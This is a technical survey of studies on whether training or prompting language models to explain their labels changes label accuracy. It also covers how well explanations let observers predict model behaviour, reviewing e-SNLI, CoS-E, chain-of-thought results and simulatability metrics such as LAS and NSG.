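Take again the man who inspects a uniform and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." There are four common ways to get both a label and an explanation:

- Label, then explanation: one model writes "contradiction" and continues with "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake."
- Explanation, then label: the sentence about being awake comes first, and the model picks the label with the premise, the hypothesis and its own explanation all in view. Chain of thought works like this.
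- Separate training tasks: one model practises labelling on some examples and explaining on others. Afterwards it can output a label without an explanation.
- Explanation alone passed to a second model: the second model has to output a label from "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake" without seeing the premise or the hypothesis.

When the label comes first, the explanation cannot change it, because a language model writes from left to right. Any effect on accuracy must come from training. Explanations give the model extra supervision, since a sentence explaining why two statements contradict each other carries more information about the task than the label "contradiction" alone. But the model uses the same parameters to predict labels and write explanations, and an explanation has many more words than a label, so much of the training may go into getting the wording right.

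When the explanation comes first, the model gets extra computation because it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. But errors in the explanation can also carry forward into the label. Suppose a model writes a sound explanation for 80% of inputs, then labels 95% of those inputs correctly but only 40% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84. A model that labels 90% correctly without explaining would lose six percentage points by explaining first. If 95% of the explanations were sound, accuracy would be about 0.92, and explaining first would help.

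Probability theory favours neither order. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, write the probability of a label *y* and an explanation *e* for an input *x* in two ways:

*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*e* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*)

The first product corresponds to predicting the label before explaining it, and the second to explaining first. An ideal model that averaged over every possible explanation would give the same label in either order. Real models usually write only one explanation, so the order matters in practice.

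### The first results on e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues ran the earliest of these comparisons in 2018, with recurrent networks much weaker than any current language model. In the table below, the first network only labels each pair, while the second labels it and then explains. In the last two rows, one network writes an explanation and another labels the pair from that explanation alone.

| Arrangement | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
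|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | n/a |
| Label, then explanation | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation alone to a second network | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Same, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Adding explanations after the label cost 0.05 points, well below the variation between training runs. Camburu and colleagues conclude that a model can provide justifications without sacrificing accuracy. They had helped this result along, though. The training loss was

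loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

and they tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, keeping the one with the best label accuracy, 0.6. So the experiment found a setting at which explaining was free, but about two-thirds of the explanations were wrong at that setting.

Labelling from the explanation alone lowered accuracy by about 2.3 points and came with much better explanations. Explaining before labelling may not be the reason the explanations were better, because these networks were trained only to explain, and Camburu and colleagues selected them for how well they predicted the human explanations. Unlike the label-first network, the best one also had an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular input words.

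The lost accuracy came mostly from faulty explanations. Given explanations written by people, a similar second network labelled 96.83% of the test pairs correctly.

### Predicting first or explaining first

Jang and Lukasiewicz repeated the comparison with T5-base. The predictor in their explain-first system gets more information than the one in the 2018 system, because it reads the original input as well as the explanation. All figures are label accuracy in per cent.

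| Arrangement | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, then a separate explainer | 90.81 | 65.05 | 57.74 |
| One model for label and explanation | 90.91 | 64.11 | 53.43 |
| Explainer, then a predictor trained on human explanations | 89.22 | 55.96 | 46.93 |
| Explainer, then a predictor trained on generated explanations | 90.34 | 65.13 | 55.94 |

The predictor in the top row is an ordinary classifier, so explaining cannot lower its accuracy. The drawback is that a different model writes the explanation, and that model receives the chosen label but no information about how the classifier chose it.

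The third row is surprising. On the commonsense questions of CoS-E, the predictor did 9 to 11 points worse than the ordinary classifier, even though it had the same input plus an explanation. It had learned to rely on explanations because it was trained on ones written by people who knew the correct answer. At test time it got a model's flawed explanations instead. Training the predictor on flawed explanations from the start recovered nearly all of the loss, and on version 1.0 the predictor did slightly better than the ordinary classifier.

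Another advantage of predicting first is that a separate predictor can learn from examples that have only a label, which cost less to collect than examples with explanations. With a tenth of the e-SNLI explanations, the separate predictor's accuracy stayed at 90.81%, while the single model's fell to 87.65% and the basic explain-first system's fell to 83.87%.

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius et al., 2022) found the same over-reliance in BERT classifiers that received the input together with an explanation from GPT-2. On ECQA, a classifier trained on human explanations was 94.5% accurate with human explanations but at most 25.3% accurate with generated ones (chance is 20%). Further training on generated explanations raised its accuracy with them to between 46.0% and 46.8%.

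That is well above the 33.8% the classifier scored without explanations, so explaining seems to help a lot here. But 33.8% is a weak baseline. The classifier judged each answer option separately, and T5-base does far better on the CommonsenseQA questions in CoS-E without any explanations. On e-SNLI, where the baseline was a respectable 89.8%, generated explanations lowered accuracy to 86.6% at best.

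Kunz and colleagues also had people rate the explanations, and the more plausible ones did not lead to more accurate labels. On ECQA, people judged the reasoning valid in 28.5% of ratings for one version of GPT-2 and 10.7% for the other, but the classifier did marginally better with the second version's explanations.

### When the explanation replaces the input

Wiegreffe and two colleagues argue that passing only the explanation to the second model suits some tasks but not others. The evidence for a film review's label is in the review, so a few extracted sentences can be enough. A commonsense question requires knowledge that the question does not contain, and people write explanations to supply that knowledge rather than restate the whole problem. In an example from CoS-E, the second model reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and must choose between "have fun",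 "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) fine-tuned T5-base in several arrangements and measured label accuracy as a percentage.

| What the labelling model reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, and outputs only a label | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Input, and outputs a label and an explanation | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
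| Generated explanation alone | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Human explanation alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Input and human explanation | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

The explanation-only system did worst on all three datasets, although its two copies of T5 gave it twice as many parameters. It scored under 2 points lower than the label-only model on e-SNLI and about 16 points lower on each version of CoS-E. The difference fits the argument, since the e-SNLI workers were instructed to write explanations that make sense on their own.

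Wiegreffe and colleagues emphasise that explanations alone do not carry enough information. The last two rows measure this. Even with perfect human explanations, hiding the input lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on e-SNLI, 5.6 on CoS-E 1.0 and 12.2 on CoS-E 1.11. But replacing human explanations with generated ones lowered it more, by 8.6, 31.4 and 23.2 points respectively. Faulty explanations were therefore a bigger problem than missing information. This comparison unfairly favours human explanations, though, because some of them give away the answer.

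One reason for the faults is that the explaining model in this system is not given the answer it should explain. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the same second model explanations from the model that outputs a label first, accuracy on CoS-E rose by about 8 points.

The label-first model is the more interesting test of claim (c) because it loses no information. Its accuracy barely fell on e-SNLI but dropped by 4.3 and 6.1 points on the two versions of CoS-E. Jang and Lukasiewicz, who used the same T5 model, found drops of only 0.9 and 4.3 points. Most of the difference comes from the models that do not explain, whose accuracy on CoS-E differs by 4 points between the two papers. Training details can therefore affect accuracy as much as explaining does. Both papers found a drop close to zero on e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training examples, and a larger one on CoS-E, which has fewer than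 10,000.

### Separate training tasks

The loss in accuracy may come from making the model produce the label and the explanation together, rather than from learning to explain. *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. Its dataset, V-FLUTE, has 6,027 image-caption pairs in which the image, the caption or both involve a metaphor, simile, idiom, sarcasm or joke. A model has to decide whether the image entails or contradicts the caption, and explain why.

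LLaVA, a model with 7 billion parameters that reads images and text, reached an F1 of 80.85 when fine-tuned only to label. Fine-tuning it to output a label and an explanation together lowered the score to 72.78, or to 74.91 with additional training on literal captions. Fine-tuning it on labelling and explaining as separate tasks raised the score to 83.26.

The 2.4-point gain from treating labeling and explaining as separate tasks is uncertain. It amounts to about 17 of the 723 pairs in the test set, and the reported significance level is *p* < 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05. The loss of at least 5.9 points from producing the label and explanation together is less likely to be due to chance. Saakyan and colleagues accepted that loss because a model that only labels may be relying on accidental patterns in the data.

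A separately trained model may also give a label and then, when asked for an explanation, give one that doesn't match the label.

### Where chain of thought raises accuracy

Writing the reasoning first can greatly raise accuracy on tasks that take several steps. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to the question "A shop sells 14 boxes of 12 pencils and takes back 30 pencils. Did it sell more than 130 overall?" To answer immediately, the model has to multiply, subtract and compare within the computation for a single word. With a chain of thought, it can write 168, then 138, and then only has to compare 138 with 130.

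In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to find out which tasks benefit from chain of thought. It raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues do not count this last gain as a success, because the same extra computation might have achieved more if used another way, such as combining the answers from several prompts.

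Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. The accuracy gain from explaining was as large as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and close to zero on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

They also split the problems into planning (turning the question into equations or logical statements) and execution (solving them). Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, and a model that wrote the plan and left the execution to a symbolic solver did even better. This explains why chain of thought helps so little in labelling a film review, which requires no calculation.

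These results come from prompting ordinary models. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default, and many of them let users switch this thinking on and off. The results for ordinary text classification have changed little. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven prompting strategies on news topics, question types, sentiment and sarcasm. Simple chains of thought typically improved performance by 1% to 3% on larger models. Methods that explore branching lines of reasoning often did no better than answering directly, and sometimes did worse, especially on small models. Many of the strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as answering directly.

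Thinking helps more with harder label sets, but it does not help on every hard task. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, thinking improved results in 12 of 14 comparisons on GoEmotions, which has many finely divided emotion labels. On simpler sentiment tasks, it lowered results in 36% to 57% of cases. Assigning diagnosis codes to German tumour records is also hard, but *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that thinking never raised the exact accuracy of the Qwen3 models, often lowered it, and made them more than 100 times slower. The task depends on knowing the codes, which a model cannot work out by calculation. Predicting how individual people answered a survey is similar, and thinking changed accuracy on that task by at most 2 points in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

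Factual questions are the main exception to the rule that explaining helps mostly with mathematical and symbolic tasks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested GPT-5 with and without thinking on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. With thinking, accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES.

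Part of the gain on FRAMES seems to come from answering more often. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly and 10.4% incorrectly, which suggests that it left about three-quarters unanswered. With thinking, it answered 64.9% correctly and 15.4% incorrectly. If the remaining questions were unanswered in both cases, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 58% to 81%, a large improvement but much smaller than the rise from 14.6% to 64.9% across all questions.

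When a model judges other models' answers, the benefit of thinking first depends on what it is judging. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), thinking raised the share of correct verdicts on reasoning problems from about 82% to 96%. On routine chat, the judge was right 93% of the time with or without thinking, so there was little left to gain.

Thinking may also fail to improve accuracy on symbolic tasks when a model already does them almost perfectly without it. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. Gemma4-31B did four of these tasks almost perfectly without thinking and scored about the same with it. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes when it wrote out its reasoning. Both results differ from the 2024 rule, under which thinking should help on such tasks.

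The effect on accuracy also depends on whether the model can use the extra steps. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) had models sort astronomical alerts into five classes and found that, among those that benefited from thinking, the stronger models gained more.

Claim (c) is therefore false for tasks that need several steps, at least when the model explains before it answers. Requiring the model to write out its reasoning on these tasks raises accuracy, whether or not the reasoning is faithful.

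### Explanations inside the prompt

A user who cannot retrain a model can still put solved examples in the prompt, with or without explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues tested what the explanations add and who should write them in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026). They gave each of four models six examples, chosen from inputs that model had got wrong without examples. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent. "Step by step" means a chain of thought with no examples in the prompt.

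| Task | Step by step | Examples only | + own explanations | + human | + GPT-4o-mini | + o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS (sarcasm) | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | n/a | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | n/a | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | n/a | 65.0 | 65.4 |
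| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | n/a | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often improve accuracy on the five classification tasks. The size of the gain varies widely by task. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the best explanations added less than one point, which is within the variation between runs. Explanations from o3-mini lowered e-SNLI accuracy by 11.6 points. On Boolean expressions and SNARKS, the gain was over 22 points.

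The gain on Boolean expressions fits the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found, since the task is symbolic. SNARKS is an exception, because it asks which of two nearly identical sentences is sarcastic, which involves no calculation. On both tasks, asking for step-by-step reasoning without giving examples produced much of the improvement, so the explanations may have worked partly by getting the models to reason before answering.

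The content of the explanations also mattered. Dhaini and colleagues paired each example with an explanation from another example in the same dataset. With GPT-4o-mini's explanations, accuracy fell by 18.1 points on Boolean expressions and 16.2 on e-SNLI, relative to a prompt with matching explanations. With human explanations on ECQA, accuracy did not fall. Explanations from a different dataset lowered accuracy on Boolean expressions by less, 9.0 points. Perhaps an irrelevant explanation is easier to ignore than one that seems relevant and supports the wrong answer.

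More faithful explanations did not reliably make better examples. Dhaini and colleagues scored the models' own explanations with two measures of faithfulness, which disagreed on about half of them. With either measure, choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about 1 point on average, and choosing the least faithful lowered it by about 4. But for the measure with the larger drop, all of the average loss came from GSM8K. On the other five tasks, the explanations that scored lowest on that measure raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, more than the highest-scoring ones did.

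### Demanding richer explanations

Accuracy can also depend on how much explanation the user asks for. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (May 2026) tested four models on image classification under five sets of instructions. The most demanding set required axioms in description logic, a formal language in which a program can check whether an object meets the definition of a category. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with axioms.

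| What the model had to write | All four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8 | 95.1 | 93.3 |
| Short free-text explanation | 93.6 | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| List of visual features | 93.1 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| Features and if-then rules | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Description logic axioms | 90.1 | 83.0 | 92.5 |

The paper treats the steady decline in the second column as evidence that explaining is harder than predicting alone. Most of the decline comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B. Without it, the total loss is about 0.8 points, and a short free-text explanation slightly improves accuracy. Llama 4 Scout classified textures more accurately with axioms (86.1%) than with no explanation (76.4%).

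The extra formality did not improve the explanations either. On the study's scale from 1 to 5, axioms scored 2.31 for covering what was visible in the image, compared with 3.62 for short free text. Asking for axioms gave both lower accuracy and worse explanations, so there was no trade-off between the two.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar data

A model can label accurately while relying on spurious cues, such as the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues trained networks that saw only the hypothesis, and on the first 100 test pairs these got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations. Since such cues are nearly useless for explaining a label, there is good reason to hope that a model that has to explain would learn to use the premise.

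In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this on six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model to output either a label alone or a label followed by an explanation, then measured accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set and on data where shortcuts fail. This data includes "hard" SNLI pairs, whose words point to the wrong label, and HANS, whose pairs have misleading word overlap, for example "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer." The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from training with explanations.

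| Model and number of training examples | Ordinary test | Hard pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, 1,000 | +1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| T5-base, 1,000 | no clear change | no clear change | −4.6 |
| BART-base, 100,000 | no clear change | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| GPT2-large, 100,000 | −0.5 | no clear change | +3.4 |

Explanations often made the BART and GPT-2 models rely less on shortcuts when there was little training data, but tended to make them rely on shortcuts more when there was more data. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family. Much of this would not have shown up on the ordinary test set. On familiar data alone, BART-base looks unaffected by explanations and GPT2-large looks slightly worse, even though GPT2-large improved on HANS.

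The tests of shortcuts also give inconsistent results. Across all the settings, changes on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27 with changes on another unfamiliar dataset, made up of SNLI pairs that people had edited to change their labels. Some of the changes are also less impressive than they look, because there are only 333 hard pairs and GPT2-large started at 55.3% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%.

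The hoped-for benefit may often have failed to appear because the models gave the label before the explanation. A model that labels first can still choose the label by a shortcut and use the premise only for the explanation. Ross and colleagues did not test models that explain first, so their results do not show whether that order would have helped.

The content of the explanations also affected accuracy. Ross and colleagues found that e-SNLI explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on hard pairs by 2.0 points, but lowered it by 2.5 points when shuffled so that they no longer matched their inputs. On ECQA, with 1,000 training examples, explanations of why the right answer is right raised ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points from a baseline of 48.3%. Explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and paragraphs that explained both lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer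 explanations to the same maximum length did not remove the loss.

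## Whether explanations help an observer predict the model

An explanation that has no effect on label accuracy can still be useful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do. Simulatability measures this, and the observer can be a person or another model. The observer's guess is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Simulatability therefore does not depend on the gold label the way the Acceptability score does, although label accuracy can still affect it.

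### Why the observer's accuracy can mislead

An observer may not need the explanation to predict the model's output. Suppose an observer knows the right answer to every question and always guesses that the model will give it. The observer predicts 95% of the outputs of a model with 95% label accuracy and 70% of the outputs of a model with 70% label accuracy. The observer's accuracy rises with label accuracy even if neither model explains anything, so a correlation between the two would not support claim (a), that more accurate models explain better.

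An explanation can also leak the label. An observer who reads "The two sentences contradict each other" can guess that the model chose contradiction without learning anything about why.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues correct for both problems. For each input *i*, they set *aᵢ* to 1 if the observer predicts the model's output correctly from the input and explanation together, and to 0 otherwise. They set *bᵢ* the same way for predictions from the input alone. The effect of the explanation is *aᵢ* − *bᵢ*, which is 1 if it helped, −1 if it misled the observer and 0 if it made no difference.

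They then sort the explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) gives the groups equal weight:

- LAS₀ = average of (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) over the explanations that do not leak
- LAS₁ = average of (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) over the explanations that leak
- LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Here is an invented example with 100 inputs:

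| Group | Inputs | Right from input alone | Right with explanation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | +0.20 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −0.10 |

With explanations, the observer correctly predicts the model's output on 88 inputs out of 100, up from 74 without them, a gain of 14 points. LAS is only 5 points, (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05, because it gives the group of 20 explanations that do not leak the same weight as the group of 80 that do. The observer's accuracy rose by 20 points on the leaking group and fell by 10 points on the other.

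The observer in the 2020 experiments was a T5 model trained to predict the outputs of the model being explained. During training, Hase and colleagues sometimes hid the input or the explanation, so that the observer learned to use each by itself. They compared four ways of building an explaining model from T5-base:

- Separate tasks, label hidden: one model learns to label and to explain as separate tasks, and writes its explanation from the input alone.
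- Separate tasks, label shown: the same, except that the model also sees its own label when it explains.
- Explain, then label: one model writes an explanation and a second model labels from the input and the explanation.
- Explain every answer: one model writes an explanation in favour of each possible answer, and a second model scores each answer together with its explanation.

The table gives label accuracy in per cent and LAS in points. The models learned from a tenth of the SNLI training data, and the CommonsenseQA questions come from the earlier version of the dataset, which has three answer choices per question.

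| Source of explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (label only) | 88.14 | n/a | 68.84 | n/a |
| Separate tasks, label hidden | 88.44 | −15.83 | 69.26 | −7.07 |
| Separate tasks, label shown | 87.98 | 4.34 | 68.95 | −1.31 |
| Explain, then label | 87.67 | 0.55 | 66.74 | 3.76 |
| Explain every answer | 87.69 | 6.74 | 68.84 | 10.32 |
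| Humans | n/a | 4.31 | n/a | 14.73 |

Explanations helped the observer more when the explaining model knew which answer it had to support, and this benefit was largely unrelated to label accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the first and last designs differ by 0.4 points in accuracy and by 17 points in LAS. The accuracies are too close to test claim (a), but the results show that two models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much their explanations help an observer.

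Hase and colleagues conclude that explaining every answer achieves roughly human-level LAS. The scores are too unstable to support much more than that. When they retrained everything with two other random seeds, the worst SNLI score rose from −15.83 to −5.55 with one and −4.66 with the other. When they replaced the T5 observer with RoBERTa, another language model, the LAS of human SNLI explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09. Giving leaking and nonleaking explanations equal weight probably contributes to the instability. About 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so half of their score comes from the other 3%.

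Three of the researchers also acted as the observer on 600 examples. The effect of an explanation on their predictions agreed only moderately with its effect on the T5 observer's, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Only 31% of the explanations that helped T5 also helped the human observers, who could often predict the output from the input alone.

### Leakage and human ratings

Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation showed why someone had picked an answer. The ratings were only weakly related to LAS. Leakage was the best predictor of a high rating, adding 0.21 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI.

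Those figures come from a regression that apparently also controlled for whether the observer was right in the other two conditions. Plain averages give a different order. On CommonsenseQA, leaking explanations averaged 2.58 and the others 2.44. The gap was larger between explanations with which the observer guessed right (2.60) and those with which the observer guessed wrong (2.34). Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the plausibility ratings in other studies.

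Most good explanations make the answer obvious, so leakage does not make an explanation bad. About 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak. But when an observer correctly predicts the model's answer from a leaking explanation, it is unclear whether the rest of the explanation helped.

### Was there really no trade-off?

Hase and colleagues also report no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which would count against claim (c), that requiring explanations lowers accuracy. The largest drops were 0.47 points on SNLI (*p* = 0.31) and 2.10 points on CommonsenseQA (*p* = 0.33), both for the model that explains before labeling.

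A high *p*-value does not show that two accuracies are equal. The CommonsenseQA figures come from 950 questions, so the standard error of one accuracy is

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 950) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

and the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is about 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change therefore runs from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A cost of several points would fit this result as well as no cost at all. SNLI has 9,824 test pairs, and the same calculation gives an interval from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.4, so a large cost is unlikely there.

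An appendix to the same paper contains evidence that labelling from explanations can reduce accuracy. Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 writing the explanations and BERT choosing the labels. They again report no difference in accuracy, but the two designs that label from explanations scored 85.67% and 85.62% on SNLI, compared with 87.01% for BERT alone. With nearly 10,000 test pairs, drops of 1.3 and 1.4 points are unlikely to be chance (*p* is about 0.006 and 0.005). On CommonsenseQA, the model that explains and then labels fell from 67.89% to 63.16% (*p* is about 0.03). The designs that treat labelling and explaining as separate tasks did not lose accuracy on either dataset.

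In these experiments, the loss in label accuracy depended on whether the model used the explanation to choose the label. GPT-2 wrote poor explanations even by 2020 standards, and its errors probably caused errors in BERT's labels.

The researchers also trained models directly to write explanations that help the observer, with a penalty for leaking. On CommonsenseQA, this reduced leakage from 86% to 75% for the model that saw its own label. Its accuracy fell by 3.4 points (*p* = 0.13), but this result is again too uncertain to show whether the training reduced accuracy.

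### Predicting the answers to other questions

Leakage is much less of a problem if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is false, but it helps the observer predict the model if the model does say that penguins can fly.

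In one of the paper's real examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer yes to the same question about pork belly, but it answered no.

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. Observers then inferred the model's answers, skipping any question that the explanation did not settle. This gives two scores:

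- precision = share of the inferred answers that match the model's actual answers
- generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions that the explanation settles

The precision score can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made models defend the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on a task of choosing which of two replies people preferred. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's, by 5.5 points on one task and 6.5 on the other. This fits claim (a), though a comparison of two models is weak evidence. Across tasks, the relationship was reversed, with the models more accurate on StrategyQA than on the preference task (75.9% against 66.7%) but their explanations less precise (79.8% against 89.0%). Part of the difference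 in precision may be because the observers were people on StrategyQA and GPT-4 on the preference task.

Across explanations of the same input, precision was almost unrelated to plausibility, with a correlation of 0.012. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues argue that noise therefore cannot explain the weak link, and that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models more predictable. Their comparison accounts for noise in the plausibility ratings but not in precision. Explanations implied answers to only about six in ten of the related questions, so a single mismatch could change an explanation's precision by 17 points. The true correlation may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.012.

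Precision also has no baseline. An observer who never saw the explanation might have predicted many of the same answers.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add this baseline. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

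NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG is 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean observers with explanations predicted every answer, and a negative score would mean the explanations lowered their accuracy.

The 7,000 pairs of questions come from seven datasets. Six consist of records, such as a patient's test results or an employee's job details, which Mayne and colleagues turned into sentences. In these pairs, the second question uses a real record that differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and salary. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, has dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models served as observers.

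All 18 models tested had a positive NSG, between 11.0% and 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are partly faithful, since they carry information about how the models decide.

Another possibility is that any sensible justification of the same answer would help. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that an employee will leave. GPT-5.2 stresses the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet stresses that the salary is low for someone of that age and education. In the second question, the employee has been there longer and has a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicts that the employee will stay, and Sonnet still predicts a departure. All five observers predicted each model's second answer correctly when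 given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

On average, though, the models' own explanations were only slightly better, with an NSG advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points depending on the model family. Substituted explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from something other than a model's special knowledge of itself.

The benefit of explanations partly reflects a correction to the observers' habit of expecting the model's answer to change. When the answer had stayed the same, observers predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. Reading why an answer makes sense may simply make observers less inclined to expect a different one.

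The small remaining advantage could come from a model's access to its own internal state. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Would this change your answer?*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same records of how one of the two behaved, then asked both to predict how editing a prompt would change that model's behaviour. The model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

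### Label accuracy beside the gain

Mayne and colleagues examine how NSG changes with model size, which is only a proxy for accuracy. An appendix to their paper gives label accuracy for the six datasets that have correct answers, and the table shows it beside NSG, both in per cent. For models with adjustable reasoning effort, the accuracy is for the medium setting.

| Model | Label accuracy | NSG |
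|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 48.8 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 57.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.3 | 29.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 61.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.1 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.5 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.4 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 34.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.4 | 26.8 |
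| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.8 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.2 | 28.4 |

In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rises with every increase in model size, but accuracy does not. The 32B model has the family's highest NSG, although it labels less accurately than the 4B model. Among the proprietary models, neither size nor accuracy has a clear relationship with NSG.

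The apparent support for claim (a) comes from the three smallest models, Qwen 3 0.6B, Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, which both label and explain badly. Accuracy and NSG have a correlation of 0.44 across all 18 models. Without those three, the correlation is −0.48, though with 15 models that could still be chance (*p* is about 0.07). Among these 15, there is no sign that more accurate models give more informative explanations.

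Label accuracy is an imperfect measure of ability here. Even the best models got a third of the labels wrong, probably because a short description of an employee or patient often doesn't contain enough information to determine the outcome. A comparison on questions with clear answers might give different results.

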